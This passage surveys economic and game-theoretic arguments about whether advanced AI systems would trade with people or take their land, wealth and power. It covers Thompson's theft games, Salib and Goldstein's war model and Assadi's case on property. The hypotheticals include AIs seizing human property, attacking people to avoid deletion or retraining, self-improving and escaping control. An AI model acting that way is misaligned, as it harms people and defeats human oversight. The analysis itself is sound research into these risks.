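Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, asks in *The future of humanity is in management* why AI should count as labour rather than capital. Investors buy it as they buy looms and trains, he argues, and in the standard equations more capital raises wages. He expects people to move up into managing AI workers and eventually to act as something like a board of directors for the whole economy. This fairly describes AI that still needs managers, but Barnett is discussing AI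 that can also do the managing and any new jobs that appear. Crawford's board of directors also depends on people owning the company, so their position would rest on property rather than wages.

### Competition for scarce resources

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described the same competition years before Barnett. They imagined people and self-directed AI systems in a Malthusian race, with each side turning resources into more of its own kind. People need food and housing to raise children, and human biology hardly changes. AI systems need energy and materials such as silicon to make more AI systems, and they keep getting better at it. At first people gain, because the machines are productive and mostly use things that people have little use for. Later the machines bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people can no longer afford them.

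Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population could shrink without starvation, if many couples decided against having children because space and education were too expensive. They also note that people use only about 0.1% of the energy the Earth receives from the sun, so the limit could be far off.

Korinek and Stiglitz propose a law against selling land to AI systems. People already own much of the scarce land, and under such a law they could go on using it whatever its price. Korinek and Stiglitz compare the result to a reservation. The ban would be necessary because owners would be tempted to sell. AI systems could earn more from the land than any human buyer, and might be more patient than the sellers. In the example above, an owner of the small field who turned down every offer would give up 150,000 a year to keep it.

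According to lecture slides by Korinek (2021), soon after machines replace workers, the gains go to people with skills that are still scarce and to owners of existing capital, but in the long run they go to the owners of land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues see a further danger if human customers lose their buying power. Firms maintain farms, pharmacies and water systems because people pay for them. If people account for a shrinking share of spending, firms may find it more profitable to serve AI systems, and some necessities could become unavailable at any price. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that entertainment in virtual worlds might be almost free while most people could not obtain anything that takes a lot of land or energy. They compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

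Owning a home would protect people less than the field example suggests. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that most of a house's value comes from the building and from being near other people. The median American house costs about $411,000, which would buy over 400 acres of Montana pasture at around $920 an acre. If the price of pasture rose 500-fold, a quarter-acre house lot valued as pasture would go from about $230 to about $115,000, which is hardly enough to live on for life. The homeowner would still have somewhere to live, unlike the tenant.

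### Why the most patient savers end up with nearly everything

Trammell and Patel focus more on capital than on land. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past because, as the rich bought more machines, the return on capital fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Returns fell because extra tools are of little use without extra workers, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Once robots can use the tools, adding capital no longer limits inequality in this way.

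The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes and 0.75 for American wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorest half own 1%. If nearly all income came from capital, income would become at least as unequal as wealth is now. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

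From there, small differences compound. A family that reinvests most of its returns grows richer than one that spends them, and the gap never closes, because nobody can catch up by working. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small savers. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything eventually belongs to those who start out richest, save the most, take the right amount of risk and can bind their heirs to do the same. Poor countries also lose their main way of catching up, which has been combining cheap labour with imported machines.

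In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) agrees that capital's share of income could rise a long way but doubts that it would reach 100%. As long as people can still earn something, a 100% share would require capital to accumulate for ever, and investors stop adding to it once the return is too low. Albrecht suggests that they want 3 to 5% a year after covering depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30% of their value each year, so chips would have to earn about 35% a year for investors to keep buying them. Scarce land would also reduce the return on capital, but this would do little to help workers because some of the income that capital's owners lost would go to landowners.

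### Whether the savers would be human

Trammell and Patel describe a contest among human owners. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that their conclusion follows from their premises but thinks they left the most doubtful premises unstated:

- The world goes on supporting human life.
- People remain the main owners of capital.
- People keep control of their decisions and invest sensibly, though AI systems far outthink them.
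- Everyone respects private property for ever, even when one person owns a galaxy.

In the essay's discussion of policy, Mowshowitz also assumes that a human government can still impose and collect taxes. Whether AI systems would respect property law is a separate problem, but people could lose their share of the world's wealth even if the systems did. If the law lets AI systems own things, they may be more patient savers than anyone else.

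Suppose people own 99% of all wealth, AI systems own 1%, and both earn the same return. People spend 3% of their wealth each year, and the AI systems reinvest everything. After *t* years, the ratio of human to AI wealth is 99 × e^(−0.03*t*), whatever the return is. The last column of the table shows how human wealth grows if the return is 5% a year.

| Years | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth compared with the start |
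|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 96% | 2.7 times |
| 153 | 50% | 21 times |
| 300 | about 1% | 400 times |

The people in this example become 400 times as rich even though they lose almost their entire share. Mowshowitz would happily accept such a bargain if people could enjoy their wealth in peace, and he sees no great harm in somebody else owning galaxies, but he worries that great wealth turns into power. The example also depends on the rate of return, because people who spend 3% of their wealth a year would slowly become poorer if it earned only 2%.

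A small share of a vast economy can buy plenty of manufactured goods but not much land. In the example, total wealth grows about 33,000-fold in 300 years. If land remained the same fraction of total wealth, its price would rise just as much, and people's wealth would buy only about an eightieth as much land as at the start, though people who had kept their land would still have it. How much land and energy people can buy therefore depends more on their share of total wealth than on how rich they are.

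AI systems need some wealth to begin with, and *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, by the researcher Beren Millidge, explains how they might get it. Millidge compares people to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats seemed well placed to own the new economy, because they controlled politics and owned most of the capital, and factories and railways needed huge investments. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, peacefully in many countries.

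Millidge thinks that aristocrats lost their position partly because new wealth came from kinds of capital that they did not own and found hard to judge. A landlord knew roughly what a farm could yield and could charge the tenant nearly all of the surplus, but he had no idea what a factory on the same site might earn, so the industrialist kept most of the profit. Human investors would face the same difficulty with firms that AI systems founded and ran. Buying a little of everything would not solve this, because the fastest-growing firms are often new, private and able to expand without outside money. Managers also know far more about a firm than its shareholders do, so people might lose practical control well before they lost ownership.

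If even 1% of wealth passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks the true figure is probably above 50%, and at 50% the original owners would have less than 1% left after seven rounds. He still expects people to be much richer than they are now for a long time, but recommends preventing AI systems from becoming independent economic actors if people want to keep control. Kulveit, commenting on Trammell and Patel's essay, cites Millidge's argument and predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

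Nineteenth-century aristocrats lost economic power because factories produced far more per acre than farms did, which made land less important. In the long run that Barnett and Korinek and Stiglitz describe, land becomes the scarcest resource, which weakens the comparison with the aristocracy. Landowners who had not already sold would be in the opposite position. Millidge's account fits the early decades of an AI economy better than the long run, because profits in those decades come from inventing new kinds of capital.

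### Taxing land and capital

Taxing land does not reduce the amount of it, and landowners cannot move it abroad. For these reasons, Trammell and Patel recommend taxing natural resources more heavily than other capital, but they doubt this would reduce inequality much. A government cannot collect more than the land earns, because otherwise nobody would want to own it. Natural resources currently earn about 5% of world income, so the tax could raise at most about that much. In practice, it is also hard to separate the value of a field from the value of its irrigation.

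A tax on land rent could make everyone rich even if it were too small to make them equal. In the example with Barnett's equation, output rises 500-fold and landowners receive a tenth of it, so total rent is about 50 times the economy's previous output. If a government collected all the rent and divided it equally, each person would receive about 50 times the old average income. The payments would rise with rents, so each person could always afford to rent an equal share of the land. Owners with more land than average would pay more in tax than they received, and some would have to sell.

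Taxing capital could raise more money, and Trammell and Patel consider a steep worldwide tax on it essentially the only way to stop inequality from growing extreme. But investors can send their money elsewhere, and they could do so faster in an automated economy. If capital earns 5% a year and a country raises its taxes, redirected investment takes around a decade to give a low-tax rival twice as much capital. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes about one year. Robot factories don't need skilled workers nearby, so investors could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space. A country that attracted most of these factories might grow too powerful for others to punish.

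Albrecht adds that a tax on capital would hurt workers while they still had jobs, because investors would build fewer machines and people with fewer machines to work with would earn less. Trammell and Patel also suggest taxing large inheritances and requiring rich people to spend some of their wealth each year. Mowshowitz replies that there may be few inheritances to tax if medicine has ended ageing, and that compulsory spending would cause enormous waste. But he thinks a very small tax could support everyone in comfort if people could still collect it.

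### Sharing out income or capital

Governments would also have to decide how to distribute the money. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control over capital they give ordinary people.

| Scheme | What people get | What it needs to keep working |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the machines | Rich owners who go on expecting one another to give |
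| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | A government that can tax firms and still chooses to pay |
| Universal basic services | Free necessities, including food and housing | The same, plus enough land and energy to provide them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | Firms that honour the state's shares, and a state that answers to its citizens |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Courts that protect small shareholders, and probably limits on selling |
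| Basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can shut down some of the machines | Devices that work and that nobody can disable or abuse |

A basic income would be the easiest of these for a government to take away. A wealth fund would be somewhat more secure because if a firm moves abroad, its shareholders still receive dividends, while the government may lose the power to tax it. Personal shares would pay people directly rather than through the state. The kill switch would let people withdraw machines from production, as workers once withdrew their labour by striking. Trammell and Ho include it mainly to show how far the principle could go, and they acknowledge the immense risks of fitting important infrastructure with a means of destroying it.

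They do not think payments to people without economic value must collapse. Every developed country already supports large numbers of elderly and disabled people whose labour is in little demand. Each rich citizen pays taxes partly because the others' taxes fund courts that would punish anyone who refused, and this could continue when nobody works. However, today's pensioners live among workers whom governments and firms still need, and many of those workers expect to become pensioners themselves.

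Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are no longer needed for production might still be able to cause enough destruction to have bargaining power. Kulveit finds this unconvincing because engineered diseases threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep its human population small and closely guarded.

The schemes also differ in how well they protect people from rising land prices. A basic income that keeps up with the price of manufactured goods could leave its recipients unable to rent a home. Korinek and Stiglitz propose either permanent rights to use land and energy or an income that rises with their prices. Giving people shares would protect them only if the companies owned land and power plants, and only if they kept their shares.

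## Models of when a stronger party trades and when it takes

Every scheme for sharing out income or capital needs somebody to enforce people's claims. Economists assume this enforcement in the growth models, but they can drop the assumption by using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. They assign each party a payoff for every outcome and work out what it would do if it cared only about its own payoff. They have studied bandits and kings this way, as well as relations between white settlers and Native Americans, in a "raid or trade" model. The same methods can show when an AI with no goodwill towards people would still buy their property instead of seizing it.

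Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own. Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi (not the Thompson who commented on Restrepo's chapter), analyses four games, and people's position is weaker in each successive game.

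### Theft that people can punish

In the simplest game, the AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people choose whether to retaliate, for example by taking the zinc back and limiting the AI's electricity. If they don't retaliate, the AI gains *S*, which is more than the *E* it gains from trade because it keeps the purchase price. If they do, it loses *P*, which is worse for it than trading. After a theft, people lose *H* if they don't retaliate and *C* if they do.

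The AI trades if *C* is smaller than *H*, because it can predict that people will retaliate. If people would lose 100 from a theft and 30 from retaliating, the threat is credible and the AI pays for its zinc. If the AI takes zinc worth only 10, people lose less by letting it go. Thompson accepts that some theft would go unpunished, just as societies tolerate some crime because catching every thief would cost too much. Small thefts could still add up to a large loss unless people punished them to discourage later ones, a possibility the model omits because its game is played only once.

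In this game, owners who can punish theft keep their zinc even if nobody wants their labour. But they need a government strong enough to punish a superintelligence, and Thompson assumes in the other games that no government is that strong.

### Escape to a rival

Suppose instead that several equally strong AIs each control their own area, and that people can move some of their zinc production between areas. The game now repeats every year. The local AI can trade, steal everything, or "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. If it steals, it gets *S* in the first year, but people then leave and it gets only *s* a year. If it skims, it gets *T* every year. Thompson assumes that *S* > *T* > *s* and that trade yields the least, so the AI never trades.

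Its choice between skimming and stealing depends on its patience. Economists measure patience with a discount factor, *δ*, the value a party puts on next year's income compared with this year's. If *δ* is 0.9, an income of 100 next year is worth 90 now. The AI skims if

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is what the AI gains this year by stealing instead of skimming. The left-hand side grows with the AI's patience and with the income it loses when people leave.

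Thompson describes a "market for theft" in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them. But people's ability to leave restrains only a patient AI. An impatient one robs everybody in the first year, and people then flee to a rival that also takes some of what they make.

### A single AI that taxes

If the AIs collude, or one of them dominates, people have no competing AI to turn to. Thompson argues that the AI would then have an "encompassing interest" in human output, an idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce much the next year, so a secure ruler can gain more from moderate taxes than from plunder. The same inequality applies, except that *T* is now the yearly tax and *s* is what the AI can take from people who have stopped making an effort.

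Suppose people produce 100 a year on some land. The AI can seize a full year's output once, after which they produce nothing worth taking, or it can tax them 40 a year. Taxing is worth more to the AI if *δ* is above 0.6, meaning that it values next year's income at more than 0.6 of this year's. At 0.9, it values the stream of taxes at 400, four times what it could seize. At 0.5, it values the taxes at 80, so it seizes the 100 instead.

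Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Some safety researchers have proposed making AI safer by giving it short-term goals, but Thompson warns that this would make a powerful AI more inclined to plunder. A patient AI might commit itself to a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted it would produce more.

Being useful might keep people alive but still leave them living badly, with little of what they produce. Thompson notes that the same reasoning applies to a slave-owner, who would provide healthcare and education if doing so raised the value of what the slaves produced. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a model in which an AI with strong bargaining power can push people below the model's baseline even if it depends on them completely.

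### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last game, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims on the same people. It has no future tax revenue to protect, so it would steal any surplus it found. People can predict this, so they produce only enough for themselves.

The AI now has three options. It can steal the little that people have, which is worth *s* to it. It can ignore them and do something else, which is worth *I*. Or it can pay them now for zinc that they will make later, which is worth *E* once they deliver. Thompson assumes that *E* > *I* > *s*. Because the AI must wait for the zinc, it values the purchase at *βE*, where *β* is its discount factor for the wait, and it buys if *β* is at least *I*/*E*. If the purchase is worth 50 on delivery and ignoring people is worth 40, *β* has to be at least 0.8. People keep their side of the bargain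 because the AI would otherwise take what little they have.

Thompson adapts this game from the economist Peter Leeson's model of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. The AI cannot steal goods that nobody has made yet, but it might be able to force people to make them, a possibility the game leaves out.

Thompson concludes from the four games that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither credibly punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is too impatient to care about their future output.

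### When machines could use the land

Thompson's games leave out what the AI could do with the land if people were gone. The following extension of the tax example, which is not in the paper, adds this. Suppose the land would yield 60 a year under machines, after their running costs. Seizing it brings the AI 100 in the first year and 60 in every later year, while taxing people still brings 40 a year. Seizing brings in more every year, so the AI prefers it however patient it is.

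The result changes gradually as machines improve:

| Yearly yield of the land under machines | Lowest *δ* at which the AI prefers to tax people |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 39 | 0.98 |
| 40 or more | None |

The AI can gain by replacing people with machines that produce less. In the example, people produce 100 but keep 60, so the AI gains from any replacement that yields more than 40.

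An AI's patience can even make it more likely to take people's land. Suppose people resist, and the fighting destroys the entire first year's harvest. Seizing the land then brings the AI nothing in the first year and 60 a year afterwards. An AI with a *δ* below two thirds would go on taxing, while a more patient one would seize the land. The long life of software therefore makes the AI more dangerous in this model, although it is reassuring in Thompson's.

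Thompson's other results also mostly depend on human output. Miners who flee to a rival leave the mine behind, so the local AI loses little if machines can run it. Refusing to work doesn't pressure an AI that has no use for the work. Only the threat of punishment still protects people, because it depends on their power rather than their productivity.

Thompson argues that comparative advantage would keep human output valuable. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc but leave that work to them because it prefers to spend its computing on interstellar engineering. As with the baker and the circuit boards, this argument fails if the land and energy that people use are worth more to the AI than what people make.

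The paper also considers a self-sufficient AI that is indifferent to what people own. It would have little reason to steal, but it might harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could bribe it to stop, if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce. It is hard to see what they could offer a self-sufficient AI, or how they would enforce the deal if they couldn't punish theft. An AI that had no use for human work could also still want people's land.

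### A war that leaves both sides worse off

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Salib and the philosopher Goldstein (2026) study AI with roughly human abilities, which could resist control but could not win a war without heavy losses. Under present law, such a system would belong to the company that made it. If its goals differed from the company's, the company would want to delete or retrain it, with the government's help, and the AI would have reason to prevent this.

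Salib and Goldstein let each side either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable it for good. They choose the following payoffs for illustration:

| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 instead of 0, and if the other side doesn't, it gets 5,000 instead of 3,000. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Laws that threaten the AI with punishment don't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

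A law against deleting AI systems might help, but Salib and Goldstein consider it fragile. The AI would fight unless it got more than 1,000 from obeying, and people would do better to leave it alone unless they got more than 3,000 from making it work for them. Together, the two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to share. If winning by surprise were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement could satisfy both.

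Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then trade people a vaccine for computing time, and a court would enforce the deal. No court could enforce a promise not to start an all-out war, since the winner might destroy the courts. But each small trade creates new wealth, and a war would end the trading. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side more than the 5,000 it could win by attacking.

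This calculation gives distant trades the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for impatience would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but this is true only if trades are frequent enough. Suppose a party values each year's income at 95% of the previous year's. If it trades once a week, all its future trades are worth about 3,000 to it, however long they continue, so it still gains by attacking. If it trades every day, they are worth about 21,000.

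The gain from attacking also includes everything the winner could later produce with the captured land and power stations. If machines could do the losers' work, an AI that won would lose very little by ending trade.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases the two sides had similar abilities, so this is weak evidence about whether trade would promote peace between people and superintelligent machines.

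### Whether AI would want human labour

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing to sell. An AI might buy people's land or minerals instead of taking them by force, but this would keep the peace only until it had bought what it wanted. After that, peace would depend on people selling their labour.

They think people might stay better than AI at a few scattered tasks for longer than most forecasts suggest. Training data is hard to obtain for some kinds of work, and robots may be worse than people at handling delicate objects. They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI trained on human writing might come to prefer that people do certain jobs.

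Once AI is better at everything, the value of human work depends on what the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If chips limit its progress, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because people can live without AI chips and the AI can pay them in goods it can easily spare. If energy limits its progress, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

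Salib and Goldstein hope that a more capable AI would solve its energy shortage, perhaps with fusion reactors, and be short of chips again. This may be right for a time, but the supply of chips, unlike that of land, can grow. In the long run, AI systems are therefore more likely to run short of energy, minerals or land, which people also need.

### Whether the law would make any difference

Realist scholars think countries obey international law only when it suits them, and a sceptic could say the same of any powerful party and the law. Salib and Goldstein answer that, unlike countries, AI companies, judges and police officers do not live in anarchy. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against written law, even if doing so would make everyone safer, and a company is unlikely to give an obsolete model its own bank account unless the law requires it.

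They add that law could help even if it changed nobody's payoffs. Once repeated trade is possible, the game has two stable outcomes. If each side expects peace, neither gains by attacking, but if each expects an attack, neither can safely stay peaceful. People could show that they intended peace by granting rights early, while they were still able to exploit AI systems freely, and this would be believable because they would be giving something up. Property rules might similarly act as a focal point.

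*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a similar game, in which people either trust an AI or try to shut it down first. The game can end in peace or conflict, depending on what each side expects. But once the AI no longer loses anything by confronting people, conflict is the only stable outcome, whatever each side expects.

Salib and Goldstein's answer is convincing about how people would behave, because courts can already punish them, but it is less convincing about an AI that no court could punish. They concede that their proposed rights would not restrain an AI that had nothing to gain from human work or could attack with almost no losses.

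### Agreements with a party that keeps growing stronger

Both sides may want peace today and still be unable to rely on it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* examines this problem with the bargaining model of war, which he takes from political scientist James Fearon. In the model, two sides divide a stock of resources. If they fight, the winner gets everything the war doesn't destroy. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% from fighting. Both therefore prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

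This works only if both sides will keep the agreement. For example, suppose people and AI systems have resources worth 100 to divide in each of two decades. People would have a 70% chance of winning a war now, but only 10% in the second decade. A war would destroy a fifth of the resources for good, and the winner would keep the rest.

| Choice | People expect | AI systems expect |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 112 | 48 |
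| People get 65 and AI systems 35 in both decades | 130 | 70 |
| People get everything now, and the AI systems use their full strength later | 108 | 92 |

Both sides would gain by keeping to the 65–35 split. But in the second decade, the AI systems could expect 72 from a war and people only 8, so the AI systems would have no reason to settle for 35 and could push people down to about 8. Even if the AI systems gave people everything in the first decade, people would end up with 108 in total, less than the 112 they could expect from fighting now. People therefore have a reason to attack while they are strong, which gives the AI systems a reason to attack first.

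Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the side growing stronger can't guarantee that it will keep the terms it accepts while weak. As examples, Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the view of some scholars that Germany went to war in 1914 partly to stop Russia's rise. He expects the problem to be especially severe with AI, which improves as developers add data and computing power, sometimes gains abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve itself. Rational parties may be able to keep renegotiating if power shifts gradually, according to research by Fearon that Goldstein cites, but sudden shifts give them less chance to.

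In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, the agreement people and the AI reach in the second period depends on how capable and independent the AI has become by then, unless they can commit to terms in advance. People may also not know how capable it is.

Some agreements change the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are letting an AI improve itself and giving people a switch that turns it off. Selling land or energy to an AI could have a similar effect. An AI that legally bought a power station could run more computers and become harder to resist in the next negotiation. AIs that outbid people for some resources could therefore become more able to seize the rest.

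The contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose carry this risk because they would let AI systems grow rich. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights, including bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. They would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI get beyond anyone's control, even if no harm had occurred yet. Goldstein also recommends capping the growth of AI capabilities, measuring those capabilities better, and expanding trade between people and AI systems.

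These remedies need to work before AI becomes overwhelmingly strong. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI of roughly human power and compares conflict with much stronger AI to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side has no costs to weigh. In the bargaining model, if AI systems had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources, they could expect 98% from fighting, so people could get at most 2% by agreement.

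## Whether AI systems would honour human property

Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to stay at peace with people as long as people have labour to sell. In Henry Thompson's games, people can also protect themselves by punishing a thief or fleeing to a rival. Suppose people can do none of this. They produce nothing anyone wants, could not win a fight, and live on rent and dividends from land and shares they acquired long ago. The AI economy would make these payments every year and get nothing in return. Whether the payments would continue depends on why anyone honours property.

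### Property as a focal point

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks AI systems would keep paying for what humans own if they owned property themselves. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the rest of America doesn't expropriate Alaska, whose wealth is roughly $1 trillion excluding federal property. Taking it would be illegal, but the other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Some of their restraint comes from caring about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks most of it comes from the damage a seizure would do to everyone else's confidence that their own property is safe. Homeowners in Ohio would wonder which state was next, and people stop building when they expect to lose what they build.

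On this view, property is a focal point, a rule that many parties follow because each expects the others to follow it. Owners don't have to like one another, be equally strong or even trade. Assadi also denies that property rests on human instinct. He points out that hunter-gatherers expected a hunter to give his kill to the group, and sometimes murdered a skilled hunter who kept refusing. If people adopted property because it lets large numbers of strangers plan and invest, machines without human feelings could adopt it for the same reason.

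Assadi's main evidence of what happens without secure property rights is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and suppressed private trade. In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast on which Daniel Filan interviews AI researchers, he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. War did some of this damage. A more serious problem with the example is that the Bolsheviks were taking property from the people who did the work. A peasant who expects to lose his grain sows less of it, but taking dividends from rentiers who do no work wouldn't reduce output in the same way.

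Filan objects in the interview that property is useful because it gets economic agents to do useful things, so an economy would lose little by excluding people who do nothing useful. Assadi responds by discussing the owners who would remain.

### Which AI systems would expect to be next

Assadi imagines three grades of AI, A, B and C, with A the weakest. Once people are obsolete, the A systems are the least capable workers in the economy. If the stronger systems rob people for being useless, the A systems can see that better models will one day make them useless too, and that they will then have savings but no protection. They therefore have a reason to oppose the robbery. Assadi adds, more speculatively, that some AI systems might want to retire and live on their wealth.

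The strongest systems might never expect to be overtaken. Filan supposes that they do 60% of the work and weaker systems do the rest. Assadi replies that robbing people might lead the weaker systems to stage something like a general strike, or at least to demand higher pay. Filan points out that the strongest systems could then seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, an option no human conqueror has had. Assadi thinks that the weaker systems might wreck their own data centres first, and that small, cheap models may always suit simple, repetitive jobs. Neither claims to know how easy it would be to wreck a valuable data centre.

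A simple calculation, which is not Assadi's, shows how much fear his argument needs. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and AI owners can seize it at no cost and divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *h*). The precedent, however, adds a probability *p* that the same AI later loses everything. On average, it gains from the seizure if

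(1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) > 1

which is true whenever *p* is smaller than *h*. If people own half of all wealth, the seizure pays unless it adds more than 50 percentage points to each AI's own risk. If they own 1%, an added risk of 2% makes it a bad bet. People whose share of wealth had dwindled, as Millidge and Kulveit expect, might therefore be safer than people who still owned nearly everything. But the calculation treats all wealth alike, and people with 1% of the wealth might still own much more than 1% of the land.

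Expropriation could also start with a single AI system acting alone. Filan suggests that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of expropriating people for some reason of its own, and that after the first case the others would have less reason to hold back. If 200 such systems decided independently, the chance that at least one would do it is about 63%. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" and hopes that AI systems with property to protect would police one another.

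### Other rules that AI systems could adopt

AI systems could safely stop honouring human property rights if they had another focal point to coordinate on. Assadi considers three: one dominant AI owns everything, only entities with superhuman skill at coordination own property, or only AIs own property.

Assadi concedes that property would not restrain a single dominant AI, since no other agents would be left to learn from its example. Such an AI might emerge if software improved itself so quickly that its owner left everyone else behind. To judge how likely this is, he uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose *r* is 2 and AI researchers speed up in proportion to their software. After one doubling of research, the software is four times as efficient. The next doubling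 needs twice as much research, but the researchers are four times as fast, so it takes half as long and progress keeps speeding up. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of research takes about 40% longer than the last and progress slows down.

Estimates of *r* vary from below 1 for soybean yields to between 2.5 and 5 for semiconductors. Assadi thinks there is maybe a 50% chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research. But that research had growing supplies of chips and data. In a sudden takeoff the number of chips would be fixed, and the AI would have to produce all its own data, which it can do for chess but not for geography. He therefore puts the chance of a software-driven explosion at 5 to 10%. This is a personal judgement from the start of 2026, based on figures he calls extremely noisy.

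Without such an explosion, Assadi expects AI to join the human economy gradually, because its skills are so uneven. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but the models he was writing about could beat almost any professional programmer at competition problems and still struggled to book a flight. That example is already dated, but the reasoning doesn't depend on it. If AI systems are better than people at some jobs and worse at others for a long time, they will have to work with people, and it will make sense for them to sign contracts and save money under human law. By the time human labour is obsolete, their savings will depend on the same legal system as everyone else's. Assadi would give property rights only to systems with goals that persist from one situation to the next, which in his view excludes the models of early 2026.

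The rule that only superior coordinators can own things would require AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly with one another. Assadi doubts that they could, because they would still have private information and face the commitment problems that Goldstein describes. AI systems might share their code to prove their honesty, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They might jointly design a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one side could hide a back door in it. A large gap in sophistication also does not normally lead to theft. Amazon, for example, does not take the property of a man selling ice cream on the beach, even though he could not follow its legal structures or internal software.

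On the possibility that only AIs would have property rights, Assadi sees no reason why the main division should be between AIs and humans, since the world could equally divide into several coalitions that include both. He thinks the law could make that division matter by denying rights to every AI. Slave revolts have often ended in indiscriminate killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the French who remained. AI systems that already owned property would have less in common with one another and more to lose from a revolt.

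In the AXRP interview, Assadi puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10% if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, pulls ahead too fast for property to matter.

### The hen and the city of mice

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider a single dominant AI plausible, and add that several AIs might merge or build one successor to pursue all their goals. They also argue that people would not be safe even if many separate AIs needed property law among themselves.

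AI systems could respect one another's property and ignore ours without contradiction, just as a farmer can take eggs from his hen without his neighbours concluding that he is a thief. The neighbours understand that the rule against theft doesn't cover hens. Two AIs dividing up resources would not need to declare that most of the Earth belongs to people who could do little to defend it. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a declaration a "joint hallucination" and think every AI would much prefer to do without it. In terms of the calculation above, they are claiming that robbing people would add almost nothing to *p*.

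To support this, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems may be able to inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty. An AI could then check whether another was likely to steal, without having to guess from how it treated people. People could not take part, because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a deceptive one. Assadi accepts that his argument applies only if AI systems still predict one another's actions from past behaviour. The dispute is therefore partly about how well advanced AI systems will be able to inspect one another. Assadi's remark about opaque networks describes existing systems, while Yudkowsky and Soares are discussing systems that could rebuild themselves.

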